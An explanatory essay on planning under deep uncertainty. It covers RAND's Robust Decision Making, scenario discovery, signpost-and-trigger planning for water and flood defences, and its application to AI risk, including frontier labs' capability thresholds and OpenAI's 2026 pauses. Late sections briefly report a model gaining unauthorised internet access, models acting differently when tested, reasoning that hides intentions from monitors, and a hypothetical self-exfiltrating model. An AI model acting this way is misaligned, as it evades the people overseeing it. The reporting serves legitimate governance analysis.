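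The way a planner divides up the futures can decide the result. If the government splits abrupt progress into three futures, led by one company, by one state or by several rivals at once, and the scores stay the same, equal weights give abrupt progress three chances in five instead of one in three. The averages become −32 for waiting, 14 for hedging and 20 for building, so the government now builds. This kind of splitting does not affect maximin, Hurwicz's rule or minimax regret, but leaving out a future can. Suppose the full defences depend on automated systems that an attacker could turn against the hospitals they protect, with scores of −30 for waiting, −50 for hedging and −150 for building. If that future is added to the table, maximin switches from building fully to hedging.

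A Bayesian is just as vulnerable to leaving out a future. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a possible argument that robust plans help, because a plan that does acceptably in many known futures may be more likely to do acceptably in ones nobody has listed. They are not sure they would endorse this argument, and the example suggests one reason for doubt. Building fully was the only plan with a positive score in all three original futures, but it scores worst in the one the government left out.

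## Testing plans against thousands of futures

A government that plans for only a few futures can easily leave out the one that matters. In *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed in the 1990s, analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, then try to revise it to cope with them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

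The method grew out of a dispute about war games. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, RAND staff who distrusted the organisation's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. RDM's developers later answered that a model too poor to predict the future can still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

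### Running the plans

In the first step of an RDM study, the people who will make the decision or be affected by it work with analysts to settle the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that calculates how each option would turn out. They don't have to agree on how likely any future is.

Suppose a health ministry wants to protect hospitals against cyberattacks by AI agents. It counts a plan as a failure if attacks close emergency departments for more than three days a year. Its current plan is a central response team. The ministry is unsure how fast attacks will grow (by 0 to 200 per cent a year), how long hospitals will take to install security updates (0 to 10 months) and what share of hospitals will depend on the same software supplier (0 to 100 per cent). It is also unsure about three other factors, including staff pay.

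Trying ten values of each of the six factors in every combination would take a million runs. Analysts usually draw a sample instead, perhaps 1,000 combinations spread evenly across the ranges, and run every plan through all of them. They score each run against a fixed standard, like the ministry's three days, or by the plan's regret in that future. A fixed standard works well when a plan must meet a legal limit or stay within a budget, but regret is more informative when some futures are bad whatever anyone does.

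The analysts next work out what the failures have in common. The ministry revises its plan accordingly, and the analysts test the new version against the same futures. Each round also shows how much extra protection would cost or how much it would reduce performance on the ministry's other goals. The rounds continue until the people involved settle on a plan.

David Robalino and Robert Lempert used an early version of the method in 2000 to study whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they kept 1,611 combinations of values that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000. The emissions these combinations projected for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. A tax alone did best where clean technology spread easily or climate damage was small, but its advantage there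 was slight. Elsewhere, combining the tax with a subsidy had lower regret. Robalino and Lempert had examined only six of the 30 inputs closely, so they ran a computer search over the other 24, which found no future that would overturn their conclusion.

### Finding the conditions for failure

A minister can do little with a spreadsheet of 1,000 results, so analysts use *scenario discovery* to reduce them to a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. They usually do this with an algorithm called PRIM, the patient rule induction method.

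PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5 per cent of the runs, from the top or bottom of each factor's range, then makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one poor cut does little damage.

Analysts judge a box by two measures:

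- *coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box;
- *density* is the share of runs inside the box that fail.

Suppose the current plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs in the ministry's study. The table shows a few of the boxes that PRIM might produce after many cuts. Each row keeps the limits from the rows above it.

| Limit added to the box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
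|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Attacks grow by more than 100% a year | 500 | 190 | 95% | 38% |
| Updates take more than 4 months | 300 | 175 | 88% | 58% |
| One supplier serves more than 40% of hospitals | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| One supplier serves more than 70% of hospitals | 90 | 85 | 43% | 94% |

The box with 180 runs holds 150 of the 200 failures, so its coverage is 75 per cent. Its density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. Outside it, the plan fails in only 50 of 820 runs, or 6 per cent. The ministry now knows that its plan is likely to fail when attacks grow quickly, hospitals update slowly and many of them share a supplier, and that staff pay hardly matters. Tightening the box further raises the density to 94 per cent, but a ministry that prepared only for those futures would miss more than half of the failures. Analysts choose among the boxes PRIM produces,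 and they generally prefer one with few limits, because people have to understand it.

PRIM's boxes have straight sides, so they fit badly when failure depends on, say, the product of two factors. With many factors, some of their limits may also reflect chance, so careful analysts repeat the search on random subsets of the runs to see which limits recur.

A more common mistake is to treat the share of runs as a probability. The box holds 18 per cent of the runs only because of the ranges the analysts chose. If they had let attack growth vary up to 400 per cent, the same box would hold about 27 per cent of the runs, even though nothing about hospitals or attackers had changed.

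Planners can still use probabilities at the end. A stronger plan might cost 10 million dollars more but fail in only 36 of the 180 runs in the box, compared with 150 for the original plan, and fail equally often outside it. If a failure costs 100 million and the runs inside the box are about equally likely, the stronger plan saves an average of 63 million when the three conditions hold. It is worth the extra cost if the chance of those conditions is above about 16 per cent.

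*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which this kind of search reversed an official conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress promised to cover part of very large losses. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee and wanted to know if renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing losses above 40 billion dollars and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay for.

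The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, so they found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, it would save them money. Congress renewed the guarantee. A Bayesian who had given compensation a reasonable probability would probably have reached RAND's conclusion too. RAND's analysis helped because it varied an assumption that the agencies had fixed at an unlikely value.

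### A water plan for Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier east of Los Angeles, wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 for a region that was changing from farmland to suburbs. It planned to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not consider climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

The analysts built a model of the region's water supply and ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030. The futures differed in six ways, including the climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency met its recycling and groundwater targets. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate behind the original plan. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 runs.

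According to Lempert and colleagues, three conditions together explained the high costs:

- precipitation fell by 10 per cent or more;
- the amount of rain and snow that seeped into the region's aquifers fell by 3 per cent or more;
- climate change reduced imported supplies by more than the agency expected.

The plan performed reasonably well under any one or two of these. Managers could therefore stop arguing about climate change in general and discuss a specific combination.

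The managers wanted to know what they had to do at once and what could wait. RAND tested a version of the plan that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set size. This version failed in about 30 runs. The managers chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Making every improvement on the list at the start would have prevented almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

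About 90 of the 95 avoided failures came from the five-yearly reviews. That result depends on the assumption that managers always notice the gap and act. Real managers might put off a rise in water bills until after an election. RAND also lacked good cost data for the improvements, so it ranked them by difficulty, which makes its estimate of the trade-off between effort and protection rather rough. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis won support for the plan even from residents who doubted climate change, though this is RAND's account of its own project.

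### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, used the same family of methods to compare new rules. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency did not simply report the percentage chance that Lake Powell would fall too low. That percentage depends heavily on which set of future river flows the modellers use, and experts don't agree on the right set.

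The Bureau of Reclamation tested each option in 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060, combining each of 400 river-flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. According to the bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), half the sequences came from three sets: flows since 1988, climate-model projections, and a drying trend with wide swings from year to year. An algorithm picked the other half from two larger collections, one of them based on a sixteenth-century drought that scientists reconstructed from natural records. To fill gaps, it repeatedly added the sequence least like those already chosen. The modellers had first removed 996 very wet sequences because they considered the high flows dubious.

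The agency defined robustness as the share of futures in which an option meets a goal. One goal is that Lake Powell never drops below 3,500 feet above sea level, ten feet above the lowest level at which Glen Canyon Dam can generate power. To keep the results readable, the agency applied PRIM to one measure of river flow at a time. For each measure, it set a threshold so that about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side met the goal.

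One option, called Supply Driven, was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over its driest decade (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The worst decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Comparing those two figures doesn't require a forecast. The agency concluded that the option would probably fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past. That conclusion is a little too confident, because the gap is less than 1 per cent and the 90 per cent rule applies only to futures wetter than the 11.9 million threshold. In futures just below it, the option could either meet or miss the goal.

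The robustness scores are more sensitive to the choice of futures. Suppose one option succeeds in every wet future and 60 per cent of dry ones, while another succeeds in 80 per cent of wet futures and 75 per cent of dry ones. If half the futures are dry, the first scores 80 per cent and the second 77.5. If two-thirds are dry, the first scores 73 per cent and the second 77. The agency presents the scores as a ranking, not as probabilities, but the ranking can also change with the mix of futures. Bureau of Reclamation modellers also tested other assumptions about water demand in the upper basin, partly because using only a few ready-made storylines can make it hard to tell which assumption causes a failure.

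Outside groups had unusual access to the analysis. Between November 2023 and November 2025, 791 people registered for a website where they could design operating rules and test them in thousands of futures, and users created 356 sets of rules. Some of this work shaped the official options. In comments published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups called the draft "an important step forward".

Others complained that the cuts were too small in some futures and that the flow estimates made too little allowance for climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. The second complaint seems overstated, since at least half of the 400 sequences contain a multi-year drought worse than any since 1906. The first is stronger. Testing a plan is supposed to reveal ways to improve it, and Brad Udall, a water and climate researcher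 at Colorado State University, said in Sentinel Colorado that raising the largest cut under Supply Driven from 2.1 million acre-feet to 3 or 4 million would make it perform much like two of the better options.

The final analysis, published in July 2026, used 400 flow sequences and the same general approach, according to RiverWare (2026). By then the seven American states that share the river had negotiated for four years without agreeing on long-term rules. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) therefore proposed a ten-year framework for setting rules, instead of fixed rules for about twenty years. It also warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) reports that the plan imposed cuts on Arizona,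 California and Nevada but left them voluntary in the upper basin.

The government signed the decision on 21 August, along with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. Both reservoirs had reached record lows in the preceding weeks, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The states had access to the same simulations but still could not agree on who should give up water. RDM helps people with different forecasts agree on a plan, but it is much less helpful when people want different things.

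### Evidence that the method helps

Few studies have tested whether these methods lead to better decisions. In the most relevant experiment, which Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues published in 2017, participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures. The researchers thought this was mainly because that group paid more attention to the worst futures.

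The experiment shows that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose. It shows that the choices were better only if one already accepts robustness as the goal. A Bayesian could say that the presentation made people give too much weight to unlikely disasters. The experiment also tested only one part of the method, not the full cycle of running plans and revising them.

Field evidence is weaker. RAND surveyed people who attended the Inland Empire workshops, but a survey can measure only what they understood and preferred. Nobody can observe how the region would have fared without the revised plan, and the plan's results take decades to appear.

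RDM does not produce a single best answer either. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, says the same about methods for deep uncertainty in general. RDM's developers intended this because they want officials to see the trade-offs and make the choice themselves, but an official with a deadline may find it less helpful.

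### Applications to AI

Most work on RDM for AI policy is still at the proposal stage. No published study appears to have taken an AI policy through the full cycle of testing a model, running it thousands of times, searching for failures and revising the plan.

The policy researcher Max Reddel made the general case in *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* and later sketched how it might work for AI. Reddel proposes an agent-based model, a simulation in which governments, companies, campaign groups and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would run it through tens of thousands of futures and use an optimisation program to look for policies that do well on several goals at once. The sketches, which Reddel calls very rough, cover fairness between demographic groups and existential risk from AI, but contain no results.

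Reddel also argues that expected-value calculations become useless when nobody knows the probabilities. That is too strong, because a break-even calculation can be useful with only rough limits on a probability. In the comments on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one reader defended starting with best estimates and then adding further analysis. Reddel agreed that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, but said that researchers have methods for selecting them and that the approach would still improve on current practice.

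Some quantitative studies address related questions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares rules for how much decision-making authority an organisation should give an AI system, using simulations in which the system's evidence is reliable, improving, noisy or degraded. The main rule reduces the system's authority when its evidence deteriorates and restores it when the evidence improves, and the study tests simpler rules on the same simulated paths. But the main rule relies on Bayesian estimates of the system's condition, and the researchers chose the test conditions in advance instead of searching for those that would make the rule fail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's work on RDM and an application to British nuclear power, so at least some people who write about AI governance know of the method.

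The main obstacle to testing AI policies this way is building the model. Engineers on the Colorado River have flow records going back to 1906 and know that water entering a reservoir must stay there, flow out, seep away or evaporate. A model of AI policy would need rules for how companies respond to regulation, how quickly employers adopt new systems and how criminals use them, and experts dispute all of these. Building a good model is also slow and expensive, even for water. At the recent doubling time of 129 days, METR's time horizons would grow about fiftyfold during a two-year study.

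Narrower questions look more promising. Without modelling the whole future of AI, a ministry can describe how a cyberattack spreads between hospitals, or how many benefit claims an office can process by hand if its AI system fails. It can then vary the speed of AI progress as one input among several. RAND researchers have suggested building simpler models quickly from expert interviews, which would suit these questions.

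### Futures outside the model

The main objection to RDM is that analysts can vary only what their model contains. Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 covers the known factors more finely but does not add a missing one. A chemist in 1930 could have simulated thousands of futures for the new refrigerants, with different prices, leaks and fires, and none would have included damage to the ozone layer. Robalino and Lempert's search for counterexamples had the same limit, because it covered only the inputs they had given the model. A large number of runs may even make matters worse if officials hear that a plan survived 1,200 futures and assume little else could happen.

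Lempert accepts the premise of this objection in his April 2025 paper on the Great Acceleration, the rapid growth in human activity since the mid-twentieth century. He writes that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". His response is to use several models instead of one, to keep learning as events unfold, and to develop plans with the people they affect.

Using several models helps if they leave out different things. For AI, analysts could build one model in which AI speeds up AI research and another in which slow changes in organisations hold back its effects, then look for plans that work in both. They should report each model's results separately, because pooling them would hide where they differ. But models built by people with similar training may have the same gap, as any model of refrigerants built in 1930 would have left out damage to the ozone layer. Involving people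 with different backgrounds may fill some gaps, since a hospital porter may know about a failure that no modeller has considered.

Lempert (2025) goes further in a later essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, arguing that experts should help find policies with good outcomes whatever the future brings. No method can guarantee that. Even in the Colorado model, some futures were so dry that very large cuts might not have been enough.

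Continual learning is probably the best part of the reply because nobody has to foresee the surprise, but it works only if there is time to respond. The Inland Empire's managers could plan to check their water supply every five years because aquifers and reservoirs change slowly, while a hospital attacked by a self-copying program may have only hours.

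## Plans that change when warning signs appear

Planners who intend to learn as events unfold have to decide beforehand what to watch, which readings should make them act, and how they will respond. One of the earliest methods for making these decisions came from work for the US Army.

### Assumption-based planning

In the late 1980s, RAND was helping the Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends, which works badly when the world changes as abruptly as it did when the Soviet bloc collapsed. RAND's researchers started instead from the assumptions in the existing plan, because planners can examine those however uncertain the future is. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

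1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Find the ones that could fail within the planning period.
3. Choose *signposts*, which show whether an assumption is becoming less safe.
4. Take *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
5. Take *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

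Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, reuses the report's title and applies the steps to a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost. Having an unreliable car repaired is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car if it breaks down is a hedge. The most dangerous assumption may be one the host never noticed making, such as that the guest likes seafood. Dewar also recalls telling a manufacturer's head of planning in late 2000 that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The planner seemed taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

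To find assumptions that could fail, RAND asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's roles and missions in it. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, such as the United Nations gaining enough military strength to enforce sanctions.

Dewar and colleagues advise against dismissing too early the unlikely ways an assumption could fail. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. An analyst could imagine that assumption failing because of an invasion, or because European governments asked the troops to leave, and would probably have considered both more likely than the disappearance of the Soviet threat. But the Soviet threat did disappear.

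A good signpost has to be hard to misread or fake. Dewar and colleagues borrow an example from Peter Schwartz, a former planner at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices might fall if western Europe dropped its informal 35 per cent limit on Soviet supplies, so Shell's planners identified people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. Shell had meanwhile cut the platform's cost and avoided overpaying for oil fields. Schwartz chose this example afterwards, and it doesn't show how many of Shell's other signposts turned out to be useless.

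Planners cannot take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a test for which ones can wait. An action can wait if a signpost would give warning early enough for the action to take effect, or if the action would work quickly enough even when started after the assumption had failed. Otherwise, planners should consider acting now.

### Maps of what can follow

Later researchers attached a *trigger* to each signpost, the value at which a prepared action starts. Helgeson describes a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport that would raise landing fees for the most polluting planes if aircraft emissions rose by more than 10 per cent. The plan also calls for attracting other airlines, as a hedge against KLM, the national carrier, moving its hub to Paris.

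A plan that has to last a century may need more than one prepared action. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) therefore maps sequences of measures. Each measure has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date those conditions arrive is the measure's "sell-by date", which is earlier in some scenarios than in others. Planners then have to switch to another measure, as passengers change trains, and the map looks like a metro map.

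In the researchers' illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can change to one of four measures:

- A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario;
- B works for about five years, after which planners must change again;
- C works for the rest of the century except in one scenario, X, where they must eventually change to A, B or D.

A scorecard gives the cost and side effects of all nine possible routes. If B is cheap, it may be worth choosing even though it expires so soon, because five more years of observation might show whether X is likely, and so whether C is safe.

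The map also shows when one decision rules out another. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years and that small improvements would add about ten more. As the sea rises, the government can let the lake rise with it or use very large pumps to hold the lake at its present level. Choosing the pumps rules out raising the lake to store more water for droughts, so a decision about flood protection would also affect farming.

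Haasnoot and colleagues assumed steady change when they estimated the sell-by dates, and they call the case illustrative. They also argue that a rough date is enough, such as between 40 and 60 years from now. That is reasonable for a lake, where planners would have decades to notice an error.

### The Thames Estuary

London has used this approach since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the centre of the city against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. It works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), staff can close the Barrier about 50 times a year on average and still have time to maintain it. Rising seas will require more closures, but higher walls upstream would limit the number by letting more of the ordinary high tides pass safely through London.

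The agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. River flows have also increased recently, but they vary so much that the agency cannot tell whether the increase will last.

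When projections change, the Environment Agency keeps the planned wall heights and changes only the dates for raising the walls. The first full update changed several of these dates, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
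| Have the upgrade or replacement working | by 2070 | by 2070 |
| Time needed to plan higher walls downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The wall-raising deadline moved because the threshold would be reached sooner. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe simulations that combined newer sea-level projections with storm surges and tidal cycles lasting several years, which will make closures bunch together. The deadline for choosing the Barrier's future moved because the agency had underestimated how long the work would take. It still expects to need the new defences in 2070, but it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20.

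The plan passed its first test, since the agency found both problems decades before they could do harm. The expensive work is still to come, and warning signs do not guarantee that future governments will pay for it. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, roughly 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

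### What it costs to keep options open

*Option value* is economists' term for what a planner gains by being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose a new barrier would cost 100 million pounds and be needed only if the sea rises quickly, which has a 50% chance of happening. Instead of building it now, the planner could spend 5 million on reserving the land, wait ten years to see how fast the sea rises, and build only if necessary. Waiting would cost 55 million on average, 45 million less than building now.

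Waiting saves less if the barrier might come too late. Suppose a late barrier leads to a flood that costs 400 million. Waiting is still cheaper on average if, in the future where the barrier is needed, the chance of it being late is below 22.5 per cent. If the chance of a rapid rise is 80 per cent instead of 50, that limit falls to about 5 per cent.

Keeping options open on the Thames costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, four of which have very similar costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an area where land is in very high demand. If developers build on a site first, the agency loses that option before deciding whether to use it.

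Haasnoot and colleagues recount David Collingridge's 1980 argument that people who cannot foresee a technology's side effects should favour decisions they can correct. With AI, some decisions are much easier to correct than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. A benefits office that automates its claims can return to manual processing while it still employs people who know how. If those people leave during a five-year trial, the office will have no alternative to automation when the trial ends, however carefully it has measured the results.

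### Setting a trigger early enough

When change is slow and steady, it is easy to calculate when to act. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year and a barrier takes 30 years to build, work has to start by the time the water is 30 centimetres below the dangerous level. If the sea rises twice as fast, work has to start at 60 centimetres below.

Many measures of AI grow by doubling, which makes the margin far more sensitive to speed. Suppose an indicator of AI-driven cyberattacks stands at 10, serious harm begins at 160, and securing the country's hospitals takes 12 months. The indicator will keep growing during those 12 months, so the trigger has to be low enough to allow for that growth:

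trigger = harm level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the indicator doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during the 12-month response, so the trigger is 160 ÷ 8 = 20. If it doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold, so the trigger is 2.5, which the indicator has already passed.

| Doubling time | Growth during the response | Trigger | When the indicator reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
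| 6 months | 4-fold | 40 | in 12 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 20 | in 4 months |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 10 | today |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 2.5 | 4 months ago |

In the last row, harm begins in eight months and the hospitals are ready in twelve. Watching the indicator more closely will not help. The government can only do the work faster, find a weaker measure that takes less time, or try to slow the attacks. Cutting the response time to six months would bring the trigger back up to 20, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two times. A government could therefore do much of its preparation for rapid change by shortening its own procedures, for instance by agreeing contracts and emergency powers in advance.

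The trigger also has to allow for delays in measurement. If officials see the figures four months late, the response effectively takes 16 months. When the figures double every four months, this delay lowers the trigger from 20 to 10.

A trigger that was right when it was set can become wrong if the trend changes. A planner who relied on the seven-month doubling time that METR reported for AI time horizons in early 2025 would have set the trigger at 49. If the indicator then doubled every 129 days, METR's more recent figure, harm would begin about seven months after the indicator reached the trigger, and the response would be almost five months late. The trigger therefore needs regular review too, at intervals much shorter than the Thames plan's five years.

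### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The largest AI developers have adopted triggers of this kind. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping to carry out major cyberattacks, and tie safeguards to them. OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical, Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, the frameworks also identify the decision-makers and commit the companies to halting work or withholding a model if the required safeguards are missing.

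California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. California's law lets each company choose its own thresholds, so it makes the triggers public without ensuring that they come early enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet that law and the EU's AI Act, applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight. The events that led OpenAI to stop work in 2026 all happened inside the company, before release.

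### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built to work on long tasks. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to design new tests. No threshold had covered these failures, so OpenAI improvised the pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI recognised this possibility on 7 August. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that.

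In this case, OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, but much of its response was not ready. In the weeks after the incident, the company was still defining security requirements for its research computers and checking each type of work separately before letting it resume. Its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting for safer environments. This was like setting the trigger close to 160 in the cyberattack example when the work required one nearer 20.

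An earlier warning came in December, when Coulton (2025) wrote in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report, that the company was assuming new models could reach the High level. The evidence about Astra came eight months later. If safeguards for Critical models take more than eight months to build, a company has to start on them before its models reach High.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the pause included evaluations of its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. In August, OpenAI had described new controls meant to stop any single breach from opening a route to the internet. A company that makes repairs under pressure, while still moving work to new systems, may well leave gaps.

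Improvisation was still needed in July, because the failures were of a kind nobody had listed, and a company that acted only on its listed thresholds would have carried on. The failures came to light because people were watching the model and were willing to stop.

One of the August changes combines the two approaches. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This sets a trigger in advance without requiring anyone to describe the event that will set it off, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, a central system could also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to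 halt, though most of the response time is spent detecting the problem and deciding to give the order.

Almost all public information about these pauses comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how many alerts staff dismissed or whether a similar event at another company went unreported.

### Noisy indicators and movable thresholds

A planner who distrusts a single reading can wait for a second, but if readings come every three months, this delays the response by three months. In the cyberattack example, with a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to drop from 20 to about 12 to make up for the delay, and a lower trigger produces more false alarms. It is often better to split the response, taking cheap, reversible steps after the first high reading and expensive ones after confirmation.

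OpenAI also handles doubt by assuming that new models might reach High, which protects against a test that misses a dangerous ability. But once every new model counts as High, the label no longer distinguishes the models that need extra care.

AI tests also have trouble meeting Dewar's requirement that a signpost be hard to fake, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning is not always an accurate account of a model's motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company trains its models in ways meant to limit the chance that they learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

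The companies can also move the thresholds. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the list of dangers. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad to see an update at all. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic has said that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

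None of this proves that competition weakened a particular threshold. OpenAI presents its rewrite as an extension of the framework, and a threshold set in 2023 may be wrong. Anthropic's condition also has a rationale, since one company's restraint achieves less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But the condition means the least careful developer can loosen the rules for the others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* adds that companies have reason to resist precise triggers of any kind, because these expose their trade-offs and limit what managers can do later.

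AI companies would find it hard to copy exactly the Environment Agency's practice of fixing the heights and moving only the dates, because nobody knows the dangerous level of an AI capability as well as engineers know the height of a wall. A company could still follow part of it by announcing any change to a threshold, with reasons, before it tests the next model. Readers would then at least know that the company hadn't changed the threshold after seeing that model's score.

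### Triggers that governments cannot see

A trigger that suits a company may be useless to a government, because the two need different amounts of time to respond. Suppose the cyberattack indicator doubles every four months, and a developer can restrict its model within two weeks. By the formula, the developer can safely wait until the indicator reaches about 147. A health ministry that needs a year has to start when it reaches 20. If the ministry hears about the danger only when the developer acts, it will have two weeks to respond instead of the year it needs.

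Laws on incident reporting narrow this gap only a little, because they require a report only after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Governments that want to prepare hospitals need to know about readings well below the companies' own thresholds.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* points to fields that have dealt with similar problems. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. AI has no equivalent for events such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers but then failing to improve itself. The paper also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared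 catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, partly because each expected the others to hold back.

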